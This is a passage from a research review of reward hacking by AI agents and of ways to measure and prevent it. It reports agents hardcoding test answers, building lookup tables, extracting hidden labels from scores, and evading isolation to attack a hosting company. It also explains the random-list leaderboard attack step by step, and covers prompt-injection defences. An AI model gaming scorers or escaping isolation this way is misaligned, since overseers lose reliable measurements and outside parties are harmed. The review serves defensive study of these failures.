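Researchers can measure reward hacking with a held-out test set while leaving everything else visible to the agent. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents 154 difficult programming problems in a folder with editable tests. They held back 30% of the test cases for each problem, up to ten. Because the agents were not told about the held-out tests, these could detect memorised answers but not deter them.

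On 145 problems with sound tests, Codex hardcoded answers once, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI (Google's coding agent) never. On nine problems whose tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the description, Codex hardcoded answers four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice. For some of these nine, hardcoding or changing the tests was almost the only way to pass. Codex used GPT-5 and Claude Code used Claude Sonnet 4, both older than the models in the recitation studies. Claude Code hardcoded more often than Codex on the problems with sound tests, so the contrast between the two agents does not hold across models and tasks. Askarbekuly and colleagues likewise say their labels for the agents, "generalizer" and "metric-maximizer", describe the programs from their experiment, not lasting traits.

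When a problem's tests were sound, no hardcoded solution passed the held-out cases. But three of Claude Code's solutions passed every test with a shortcut that does not solve the problem in general, because the held-out cases had the same gaps as the visible ones. Four solutions that did not cheat passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. An LLM judge that read the code was more reliable than the held-out tests, although the researchers had only 12 confirmed cases of misconduct for comparing judges.

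*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) has 30 tasks, ranging from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the held-out tests deliberately combine features as a user would. For a database, separate visible tests might cover joining tables and grouping results, and a held-out test would require both in one query. *SpecBench* measures reward hacking as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

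The researchers tested three search methods, including an autoresearch loop, and none was consistently safer. Claude Code's gap was between 43 and 48 percentage points with all three. Codex had its largest gap with autoresearch, but OpenCode, an open-source agent, had a smaller gap with autoresearch than with a branching search called AIDE.

The most extreme case came from an AIDE run in which Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. An early version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. A later version was a 2,900-line table that matched the test programs to stored outputs. It passed none of the held-out tests, but the search chose it because it passed 97% of the visible ones.

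Codex obtained the expected outputs by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler on the same machine, so hiding the outputs would not have prevented this exploit. To prevent it, the researchers would have had to hide the test programs or remove that compiler.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote code for each feature separately, and the parts did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking because the written specification requires the features to work together. But an honest programmer who found the combinations too difficult would produce the same gap between visible and held-out scores, so the gap measures lack of ability as well as exploitation.

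An attempt to close the gap supports this reading. Adding tests of combined features to the visible set reduced the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but increased it by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed it on several others. The database result improved because the agent could see from the new tests what was missing.

### When an agent can investigate the scorer

An agent that can run commands and use a network can investigate a hidden scorer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

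METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the scorer worked, not by stealing answer keys. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They had already found a way to produce the expected answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, a check that OpenAI had not implemented. If the agents had known this, they could have cheated by submitting the answers and would have had less reason to investigate the scorer.

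METR's account has several limitations. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at events between 7 and 13 July. They had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read, and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The data left out a small part of the agents' activity. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from omissions noted in the text. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that it wanted to encourage companies to invite outside investigators, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

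The investigation had no comparison group of agents that knew how the scorer worked, so it cannot show that secrecy caused the attack. The impossible tasks may have mattered more, and OpenAI described one of the models involved as highly persistent. The results from Zhong and colleagues suggest comparing agents that can report a task as impossible and stop with agents that cannot.

### Separating the four changes

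Hiding tests removes exploits that require a particular expected value, as long as the agent cannot get that value elsewhere. In the recitation loop, the redesign as a whole eliminated hardcoded verse numbers. But the loop still kept any change that improved the training score, and Codex continued to make changes that raised this score without improving results on new recordings.

To find out which changes stopped the memorising, researchers would need a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of them. They could hold back the same 107 recordings throughout, so that every agent trains on the same data, and vary three things:

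- whether the failure report prints the correct answers
- whether the agents know about the held-out set
- whether runs share a version history and memory.

This gives eight combinations. Running each combination three times with each of two agents would take 48 runs of at most an hour each. For each agent, researchers could compare the 12 runs that include a given change with the 12 that don't. Askarbekuly and colleagues think the most valuable next step is an experiment that varies only disclosure. That experiment would be cheaper, but it would not show whether the warning works only when the answers are also missing from the report.

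Two of these factors may need to be split further. Removing answers from a report is different from keeping them out of the agent's reach, which would require running the scorer on a separate machine. The warning also did two things: it said that a held-out set existed, and it advised that memorising would not help. Because small changes in wording had large effects in *ImpossibleBench*, researchers should test a warning that mentions the held-out set without giving the advice.

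The experiment should record the number of hardcoded answers and the gap between training and held-out error, because the redesign eliminated the hardcoding but left a large gap. Every run should also include the same number of experiments. Otherwise, a change that only made the agents stop earlier could appear to have stopped them from memorising.

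## Learning hidden answers from the score alone

Moving the answers to another machine does not fully hide them if that machine returns a score, because the score depends on the answers. Suppose an agent submits 10,000 yes-or-no predictions and learns what percentage are right. If it changes one prediction and resubmits, the score moves up or down by 0.01 percentage points, which reveals the correct answer to that question. About 10,000 submissions would reveal the whole answer key, but an agent needs far fewer to raise its score well above its true ability.

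### Climbing a leaderboard without reading the data

Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, returns scores in this way. Teams upload predictions for questions whose answers the organisers withhold. A public leaderboard shows each team's score on some of the questions, and scores on the rest determine the final ranking.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on such leaderboards that ignores the questions entirely. In a slightly stronger form, it works as follows:

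1. Write k lists of random yes-or-no answers.
2. Submit each list and note its score.
3. Reverse every answer in the lists that scored below 50%.
4. For each question, take the majority answer across all k lists, and submit the result.

Blum and Hardt discard the low-scoring lists instead of reversing them. Reversing them uses all k lists, because a list that is wrong more than half the time is as informative as one that is right equally often.

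If the leaderboard scores n questions, a random list gets half of them right on average, with a standard deviation of √n/2. After the reversals, no list scores below half, and the average score is

1/2 + 1/√(2πn).

With n = 10,000 that is only 50.4%, but the majority vote combines the small advantages of all the lists. The average number of correct votes on a question exceeds k/2 by k/√(2πn), and the standard deviation is about √k/2. By the normal approximation, the majority is right with probability

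Φ(√(2k/(πn))) ≈ 1/2 + (1/π) × √(k/n),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The simpler form on the right holds when k is much smaller than n. On questions that the leaderboard does not score, the votes remain random and the accuracy stays at 50%.

| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote | Majority vote on unscored questions |
|---|---|---|---|
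| 25 | 51.0% | 51.6% | 50% |
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% | 50% |
| 400 | 51.5% | 56.3% | 50% |
| 2,500 | 51.8% | 65.5% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.7% | 50% |

The second column shows best-of-n selection applied to guesses, which barely improves after the first hundred lists. The majority vote does much better because it uses every score, not just the highest. The contestant can also write all the random lists in advance, so only the final submission depends on the feedback.

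Rounding the scores gives little protection. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack still works if each reported score is off by as much as 1/√n, which is one percentage point when n = 10,000. Kaggle rounded much more finely, to five decimal places. The attack works with coarse scores because it uses only whether each list scored above or below 50%. Weighting lists by how far they scored from 50% would raise the result for 400 lists only from 56.3% to 57.9%.

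Moritz Hardt also simulated the attack on the Heritage Health Prize, a two-year Kaggle contest with a $3 million prize fund in which teams predicted hospital stays. In the simulation, 700 submissions lowered the error from 0.462 to 0.452, which would have moved a team from 146th to 6th on the public leaderboard. One real team made 671 submissions, so 700 is realistic. The gain would not have carried over to the final ranking, which used other patients.

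Hardt did not have the contest's answers, so his notebook, *The Leaderboard Problem*, generates artificial ones and adds independent random errors to them to create two starting solutions. The attack then searches for the best mixture of the two, which works well only if they make different mistakes, and real submissions often make the same ones. The notebook also treats a published benchmark score as a mean square when it is the square root of one. As a result, 91% of the simulated patients have no hospital stay, whereas the correct value would imply 82%. The predicted rank is therefore a rough illustration, but the derivation above does not depend on it.

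### Reporting only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, gives contestants a new score only when they have clearly beaten their previous best. The organiser chooses a step size, η, and handles each submission as follows:

1. Compute the submission's error on the hidden answers.
2. If the error is more than η below the best one reported so far, round it to the nearest multiple of η, report it and store it as the new best.
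3. Otherwise, report the old best again.

A contestant who submits random lists will mostly see the same number, and cannot tell which lists did slightly better than chance.

The Ladder guarantees that the reported best stays close to the true error of the best submission so far. With a suitable step size, the gap is at most of the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

with high probability, whatever strategy the contestant uses. By comparison, the attack gives an ordinary leaderboard an error of the order of √(k/n), which grows much faster with the number of submissions. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n), so the Ladder may not be the best possible.

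The proof relies on counting the different sequences of feedback a contestant could receive. Since errors lie between 0 and 1, the reported best error can fall only about 1/η times. A complete record of the feedback needs to list only when it fell and to what value. So few records are possible that standard statistical bounds can cover, all at once, every submission a given strategy could make in response.

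The guarantee is weak for contests of moderate size. With n = 10,000 and the most favourable step size, Blum and Hardt's formula puts the reported best score within about 16 percentage points of the truth after 400 submissions, with 95% probability. The random-list attack moves an ordinary leaderboard by only 6 points with the same number of submissions. After 7,100 submissions, the guarantee widens only to 17 points, while the attack would have moved the ordinary leaderboard by 25. The proven advantage therefore appears only in long searches.

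In simulations, the Ladder did much better than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt adapted the attack to the Ladder and ran it on a leaderboard with 4,000 scored labels. The reported error stayed within the range expected from the best of k random lists. However, the theorem covers the version with a fixed step, while they tested a variant that sets its own step size with a significance test, which they describe as mainly heuristic.

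A contestant with several accounts can get around a Ladder that tracks each account separately. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of hidden data sufficient for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The same problem would arise if parallel agents each had their own Ladder and shared what they learned, so nine agents would need about nine times as much data as one. Blum and Hardt suggest a more conservative arrangement that uses one Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard and does not assume that contestants have only one account.

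### Checking against a reusable held-out set

The Ladder suits a contest, where only the best result matters. Researchers who want to check many different findings against the same data need another method. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose one called Thresholdout. The analyst can use the training data freely but can reach the held-out set only through the algorithm:

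1. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a program's error rate.
2. Thresholdout compares its average on the training data with its average on the held-out data.
3. If the two are close, Thresholdout only confirms this, and the analyst keeps the training figure.
4. If they are far apart, the analyst has overfitted, and Thresholdout returns an estimate with random noise added.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one data point can affect an output. Dwork and colleagues prove that the answers stay accurate even when the number of checks grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of overfitted checks grows no faster than the square of that size. The proof assumes that the data points are drawn independently from the same distribution.

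An analyst who mostly avoids overfitting can therefore keep using the same data for a very long time, but one who tries to overfit will exhaust it sooner. Some limit of this kind is unavoidable for practical algorithms because, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer many more than n² arbitrary questions from n data points when each question may depend on earlier answers. The Ladder avoids this limit because it guarantees an accurate score only for the best submission.

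Dwork and colleagues also give a simpler argument based on the length of the feedback. If everything the analyst has learned from the held-out set fits into b bits, that feedback can lead to at most 2^b different next programs. If the held-out score of any program chosen in advance is misleading with probability β, then after b bits of feedback the next program's score is misleading with probability at most 2^b × β.

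With 10,000 held-out cases, the probability that the score of a program chosen in advance is off by more than 5 percentage points is below 4 in 10²². A loop can receive up to 66 yes-or-no answers before this bound exceeds 5% for the next program. An exact score can take 10,001 values and so carries up to 13.3 bits, so five exact scores reach about the same limit. These are worst-case limits, and most loops will waste much of the information they receive.

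A record of yes-or-no answers takes fewer bits when "yes" is rare. If a loop checks 400 programs and stops after the fifth "yes", there are about 84 billion possible records, few enough to encode in 37 bits. This helps explain why a simple rule of keeping clear improvements may overfit less than the number of experiments suggests. Blum and Hardt point out that analysts who use the held-out set only to see whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect running the Ladder. This does not apply to a coding agent that also reads the exact score and a list of failed cases.

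### Measuring how much information the scores carry

Counting bits treats all feedback as equally useful. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, replace the count with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let T be the result that an analyst finally chooses to report, and let φ be the list of scores that all the possible results would get on this data set. If each score is an average over n independent cases, the expected amount by which the reported score overstates or understates its true value is at most

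σ × √(2 × I(T; φ) / n),

where σ describes the spread of a single case and I is the mutual information in nats (one bit is 0.69 nats). The cases must not have heavy tails. For right-or-wrong scores, σ can be set to 1/2.

If the analyst chooses the result before seeing any scores, the mutual information and the bias are both zero. If the analyst picks the highest of m equally good candidates with independent scores, the mutual information is log m. For 100 candidates with normally distributed errors, this limits the bias to at most 3.03 standard deviations, and the actual bias is 2.51. The mutual information here comes entirely from the analyst's choice, not from anything the generator reads.

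The bound also shows that the random-list attack is fairly efficient. With 400 lists, the attacker uses 400 yes-or-no facts about the hidden answers, which carry at most 277 nats of information. For n = 10,000, the bound allows a bias of up to 11.8 percentage points, and the attack achieves 6.3. Both figures grow with the square root of the number of submissions while that number is well below n.

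A designer can therefore estimate the risk from how much information about the held-out cases has reached the final choice, not only from which files the agent can open. This amount is hard to measure for a coding agent, but the length of the feedback gives an upper limit. A small amount shows only that the score would be similar on new cases drawn and graded in the same way. The scorer could still have a consistent bias, such as an LLM judge's preference for certain vocabulary.

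### Why reused benchmarks have held up

People have reused test sets for years with less damage than these attacks might suggest. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The leading submissions did slightly worse on the public part of the data than on the private part. Overfitting would produce the opposite, and random variation could explain the difference. Replacing Kaggle's leaderboard with the Ladder changed the ranking very little.

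Larger studies have had similar results. Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and final scores in more than a hundred Kaggle contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new set, but models that did better on the old set also tended to do better on the new one. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder images rather than to reuse of the old test set.

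These results may not carry over to automated agents, which can submit far more often. The teams in the photo contest averaged nine submissions each. On a yes-or-no task with 3,600 scored labels, about the number in that contest, the random-list attack would gain less than 2 percentage points with nine submissions but 25 points with 2,500. Most contestants were also trying to build good predictors, and the final ranking gave them no reason to extract labels. Neither is true of an agent that optimises only the returned score, although it may still overfit slowly if it uses the score only to confirm clear improvements.

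Private testing allows another form of selection because developers can see many scores and publish only one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues examined Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks language models by users' votes on pairs of anonymous answers. They reported that Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, and argued that this practice favours large developers. The site's operators disputed the analysis and replied that one developer's choice to submit more models for testing is not unfair to the others.

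The highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would look about two standard errors better than it is. New votes on the released model would gradually correct that error, but not the advantage gained from a style that voters like and that makes answers no better.

Repeated testing can also reveal what kinds of task a private benchmark contains. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, model an evaluator who draws tasks at random and reveals some in each round. At first a developer does best by improving across the board, but as it sees more tasks it can specialise in those the evaluator tends to choose. Their upper limit on the resulting loss of general performance is

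4B × m / (m + F),

where m is the number of tasks revealed, F is the number of possible tasks and B is the largest difference in performance between two models on any task. The loss can never exceed B, so the limit is informative only until m reaches a third of F. With 1,000 possible tasks and 20 revealed each week, that takes about 17 weeks. The formula doesn't show that specialisation happens this fast, but it does suggest that a benchmark needs new kinds of task as well as new examples of the old ones.

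### Agents that inferred labels

Anthropic has reported a case in which agents extracted hidden labels. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open research problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered, where 0 means no improvement on the weak model and 1 means matching a strong model trained on correct labels. The researchers removed all correct labels from the agents' workspaces, and the agents submitted predictions to a remote server that returned the score.

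The agents raised the score on a chat dataset to 0.97 in 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days. But on yes-or-no tasks, agents also took the five test questions they were least certain about, submitted both possible answers for each while keeping all their other predictions the same, and checked which version scored higher.

Five labels can add at most five correct answers, so this exploit alone probably raised the scores very little. But it shows that agents can discover the method without instructions, and they could extract more labels just by making more submissions. In an extreme case, an agent also trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best test score and used it to train the next generation. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions effectively turned their test set into a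 validation set, which is data used to choose among candidates.

Limiting submissions helped only when the cap was very strict, at around ten submissions across hundreds of hours. Under looser caps, the agents budgeted their submissions and used the same exploits. Wen and colleagues also patched the environment, but the agents found new exploits. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the company detected and disqualified entries that gamed the task. The paper recommends using evaluations that agents cannot tamper with and having humans inspect both results and methods.

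Tests on other datasets suggest that some of the improvement was real. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and the second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. The researchers could still tune the methods' settings for these datasets, so the tests were not completely independent. When they tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, it brought no statistically significant improvement. These are Anthropic's own figures. Wen and colleagues do not count how often agents extracted labels.

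A follow-up changed what the agents could submit. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents train small models to behave more safely and send the trained weights to a separate evaluator. The agents never saw the test examples, so they could not change one answer at a time and watch the score. The evaluator still returned a score for each benchmark, but a further benchmark was kept secret. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark for all ten kinds of unsafe behaviour in the study.

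The visible benchmarks still had selection bias under the new design. The researchers note that the best score is too high because it is the highest of about 150 noisy ones. They also used the secret benchmark to choose which leading method to examine further, so they ran the final test of that method on separate simulated conversations.

### Testing defences on a sealed audit

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, compare several of these defences under the same attack. They study agents that earn rewards for learning to predict better. Their reward is the change in prediction error on a fixed set of audit data that the agent cannot inspect or alter:

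reward at step t = error before the step − error after the step.

If the error goes from 5 to 3, back up to 4 and then down to 2, the rewards are 2, −1 and 2. They add up to 3, the overall improvement, so an agent cannot gain extra reward by forgetting something and learning it again. It could if increases in error did not reduce the reward. In an experiment with such a reward, agents accumulated 1.42 points while their performance became slightly worse.

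With a finite audit set, the measured error may differ from the true error. If the difference is at most Δ for every model the agent could reach, total reward can exceed true improvement by at most 2Δ, however many steps the agent takes, because the intermediate errors cancel and leave only those at the start and end. Mittal and Gupta checked this argument with the proof software Lean. Showing that Δ is small is difficult, because an agent with enough feedback may reach models that fit the audit set by chance or memorise it.

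To test this, they let an attacker make 8,000 queries to an audit set of 200 examples. The attacker saw only the returned scores and won if reward exceeded true improvement by more than 1.64. Each condition had 20 runs:

| How the audit released scores | Average excess reward | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores on the same examples | 3.24 | 20 |
| Scores on fresh subsamples | 1.37 | 0 |
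| The Ladder | 0.00 | 0 |
| Rounded scores | 0.00 | 0 |
| One-shot release | 0.00 | 0 |

The threshold of 1.64 is too low to show that the exact scores broke the 2Δ limit. It matches their formula for 8,000 models chosen before anyone draws the audit data, with a 5% chance of failure. An attacker who adapts to the scores can reach many more models, so the true Δ must have been larger. As a test of defences, however, the threshold is generous, because fresh subsamples pass even though they left an excess of 1.37, more than two-fifths of the excess without any defence.

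The success of rounding does not contradict Blum and Hardt's proof that their attack survives it. Mittal and Gupta's attacker targeted a single cell of the grids that the models had to predict, and rounding can hide the effect of such small changes. Blum and Hardt's attack uses random lists, whose scores typically differ by about 1/√n, and moderate rounding does not hide differences of that size. A defence that stops one attack completely may therefore fail against another, so the table does not show that rounding is as safe as the Ladder.

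More audit data also helped. With exact scores, the attacker won every run when the audit set had 800 examples or fewer, and none when it had 3,200 or more. The held-out set for an unattended loop therefore has to grow with the number of scores the loop will receive, unless the designer releases less information with each score.

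## Tagging where information came from

To limit how much a score reveals, a designer has to know where it goes. It may enter a log, a prompt, a failure report or the choice of the next parent, and each of these can influence something else. A provenance tag is a label that records where a piece of data came from and carries over to anything the system computes from it. Computer scientists developed such tags to protect secrets, and security researchers now use them to protect AI agents from malicious instructions. The same method might keep a score from steering a generator.

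### Labels against malicious instructions

An agent that reads emails or web pages may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in them, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner called FIDES. A planner is the part of an agent that decides which tools to call, and FIDES relies on labels instead of trying to recognise malicious text.

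A label in FIDES records whether data is trusted and who may read it. When the system combines data, one untrusted source makes the result untrusted, and only people who may read every source may read the result. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document and Ben, Carl and Dana may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both.

The system works as follows:

1. When a tool returns data, a wrapper around the tool attaches a label to each field.
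2. If a field has a stricter label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
3. The planner can pass the variable to another tool, or to an isolated language model that has no tools. The isolated model's answer goes into a new variable with the combined label.
4. If the planner reads a variable directly, the whole conversation takes on its label.
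5. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. For example, a bank transfer may require a trusted conversation.

Suppose a user asks to send a colleague a summary of three emails. The planner never reads the emails. It has the isolated model summarise them and passes the summary on by its variable name. A malicious email can corrupt the summary, but it cannot change the recipient or trigger another tool.

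*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, which takes a similar approach. According to Costa and colleagues, CaMeL's planner works in code, and CaMeL, like FIDES, draws on the idea of separating the model that plans from the model that handles untrusted text.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated workplaces. The basic planner in the table reads all tool results directly. The underlying model was GPT-4o, and the completion rates come from runs without attacks.

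| Planner | Policy checks | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | no | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic | yes | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES | no | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES | yes | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy check stopped every attack with either planner. The main benefit of FIDES was that it completed more tasks with the check in place. Averaged over the four workplaces, the basic planner's completion rate fell from 84% to 42% with checks, while FIDES with checks reached 50%. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the basic planner grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

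The attack counts leave out cases that Costa and colleagues judged harmless or wrongly scored, including attacks that only altered the text of a result. The labels also suited the test unusually well, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. In practice, someone has to decide which data to trust before seeing the attacks.

### Information that passes without copying

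A program can reveal a secret without copying it. For example, a program that prints "yes" when a secret number is even and "no" when it is odd reveals one bit of the number. Dorothy Denning's 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* distinguishes explicit flow, in which a program copies or computes with a value, from implicit flow, in which the value determines what the program does next. The paper also introduced the ordered labels that FIDES uses.

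Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982) gave the strictest condition, noninterference. It requires that changing secret inputs never changes what an outside observer can see, which rules out both kinds of flow.

FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. For any fixed sequence of tool calls, the public results must be the same whatever the secret data contains. An observer may still learn something from the sequence the agent followed. Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy because noninterference would in effect forbid an agent from using any tool with public effects after reading something secret.

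Implicit flows are harder to trace in language models than in ordinary programs, because a model has no visible branch where one value decides the next step. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines them by whether the agent would have acted differently if neutral text had replaced the source. Its auditing tool, NeuroTaint, first looks for traces of the source in the action. If it finds none, it uses a language model to answer the counterfactual question.

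Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios, half of which contained a real flow. Its reported rates imply that it found about 187 of the 200 flows and raised about 16 false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the two kinds of error, was 0.93, compared with 0.52 for a baseline modelled on FIDES. Cai and colleagues built the benchmark themselves, and the counterfactual answers are a model's predictions, not results from rerunning the agent.

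### Putting a tag on the score

Before these systems existed, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested preventing an agent from understanding how its reward arises, or isolating it from the reward signal in a sandbox. Tags would make such a read restriction more thorough. The designer would tag the score and everything computed from it, such as a judge's comments or a list of failed cases, and bar tagged values from the generator's input.

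This blocks the explicit flow. It would have stopped the failure reports in the first recitation study from passing the correct verse numbers to the coding agents. It would also block less obvious routes, such as a saved note that paraphrases a score, if the note keeps the score's tag.

The implicit flow remains. Suppose the selector keeps one of 16 candidates, and the generator receives the winner, without its score, as the starting point for the next round. Which candidate won depends on the scores, so the choice can pass on up to

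log₂ 16 = 4 bits

of information about them. Ten rounds can pass on up to 40 bits, enough to distinguish about 1.1 trillion different histories of choices, though the generator never reads a tagged value.

A round carries the full 4 bits only if, before scoring, all 16 candidates are equally likely to win. If one candidate wins 90% of the time and the other 15 share the remaining 10% equally, the choice carries about 0.86 bits. This information also counts towards the mutual-information bound on overfitting.

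In computer security, an implicit flow does harm when an observer decodes it, but selection can change a generator's output without the generator decoding anything. If the generator revises a winning candidate that contains padding, the next candidates will probably contain padding too.

Even noninterference, the strictest condition in the security literature, would not remove this pressure. Best-of-n satisfies it with respect to the generator, because nothing carries over from one prompt to the next and changing every score would leave the generator's input the same. Users still receive the answers that exploit the reward model, because best-of-n uses the scores to choose an answer after the generator has finished.

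### Whether survivors should inherit the tag

The designer could extend the tag to cover implicit flows, so that every candidate that survives selection inherits it. The rule against tagged input would then block all survivors from the generator, and the loop could not build on its own results. If survivors do not inherit the tag, the loop can run, but the tag does not track selection pressure. Separating roles, as PROCTOR does, leaves the same gap, because the orchestrator still keeps or rejects patches by their pass rate.

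As a compromise, the generator could read tagged candidates while the tag merely recorded their history. But such a tag soon stops distinguishing anything. Suppose a designer distrusts one LLM judge and tags the 1% of programs that it helped to select. Each program in the next generation draws on three programs chosen at random, and inherits the tag if any of them has it. The untagged share is then cubed in every generation:

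| Generation | Share of programs with the tag |
|---|---|
| Start | 1% |
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 3 | 24% |
| 4 | 56% |
| 5 | 91% |
| 6 | 99.9% |

If the designer tags the loop's main score instead, every survivor carries the tag after one round.

Security researchers call this spread label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated it in networks of agents that pass data to one another. Each task consisted of interdependent tool calls, some of which introduced a sensitive label. An agent that received labelled data kept the label for the rest of the task. The researchers measured the share of tool calls that introduced the label or ran under it.

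The network's layout affected this share. With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, routing everything through a central agent raised it by about 5 percentage points compared with direct links between the agents that needed to communicate. A ring raised it by about 3 points. Adding agents also slowed the spread, as did assigning the sensitive calls to only a few of them, but none of these changes stopped it. Gregory and colleagues conclude that a system also needs a way to remove labels safely. Their simulation used no language models, and they measured how many steps a strict policy might block, not how many tasks would fail.

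One way to relax a label is to record how much information it represents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes soft labels, which estimate how much an output reveals about each source. FIDES has a simpler version, which Costa and colleagues did not test. The planner can restrict the isolated model to a yes-or-no answer, and the label then records that the answer carries at most one bit. A policy may let such an untrusted answer influence an important action, because one bit is too small to contain a malicious instruction.

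That reasoning does not apply to scores. Wahi's selector adopted the prompt with the deleted rubric based on a single comparison of two error figures. The number of bits in a score limits how many different choices it can lead to, but does not show whether the choice is good.

The analogy with prompt injection also has a deeper weakness. An agent should never take orders from an untrusted email, so a policy can forbid it from doing so. But a designer wants the score to influence the loop, and objects only to the influence of the scorer's mistakes. A tag on the score can't separate the two because they arrive in the same number.

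No experiment appears to have tested provenance tags against reward hacking, so the case for them rests on analogy and argument. The most similar training method is GRAFT, described in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026). It steers what the model learns about reward hacking into a part of the network called the FORGET adapter, which developers remove before deploying the model.

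In the paper's test environments, GRAFT reduced reward hacking more than any other method the researchers tried, and the model still improved at the intended tasks. Penalising detected hacks, or filtering them out of the training data, still left high rates of hacking that the monitor could not detect. GRAFT also needs a monitor to recognise some of the hacks. Its labels describe behaviour, whereas a provenance tag would record which score had influenced the result, so these findings are weak evidence about how well provenance tags would work.

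### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

Some designs change what the score can reinforce instead of hiding the score from the agent. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes an agent's incentive to observe something from its incentive to control it. Restricting what the agent can read addresses the incentive to observe. To remove the incentive to control, a designer has to cut the causal path that runs from the agent's action, through the thing it might control, to its reward.

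Developers already do this when they run tests on a separate machine. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training in which a model submits a code patch and a separate environment grades it. Any changes the model has made to its own environment do not carry over to the grader. The patch can still exploit a gap in the tests, so another model checks for reward hacking, and a patch that it classifies as a successful hack earns no reward.

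Separation is harder when the agent can influence the feedback, for example by changing a user's preferences. For this case, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes asking for feedback on a different action from the one the agent takes. In each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other. Training then makes the rated action more or less likely, according to the rating.

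Suppose an agent can either work, which deserves a rating of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever rating the supervisor gives. In ordinary training, pressing the button earns 10 and working earns 1, so the agent learns to press it. With decoupled approval, if the agent presses the button 20% of the time, the button adds an average of 2 to every rating. Questions about working then receive 3 on average and questions about pressing the button receive 2, so working still rates 1 higher.

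The proof generalises this example. Let k be the action the supervisor rates, s the current state, π the policy and c the amount that tampering adds to the rating. Because c depends on the action the agent takes and not on k, its expected contribution to the training update is

average of c × average of ∇ log π(k | s) = 0,

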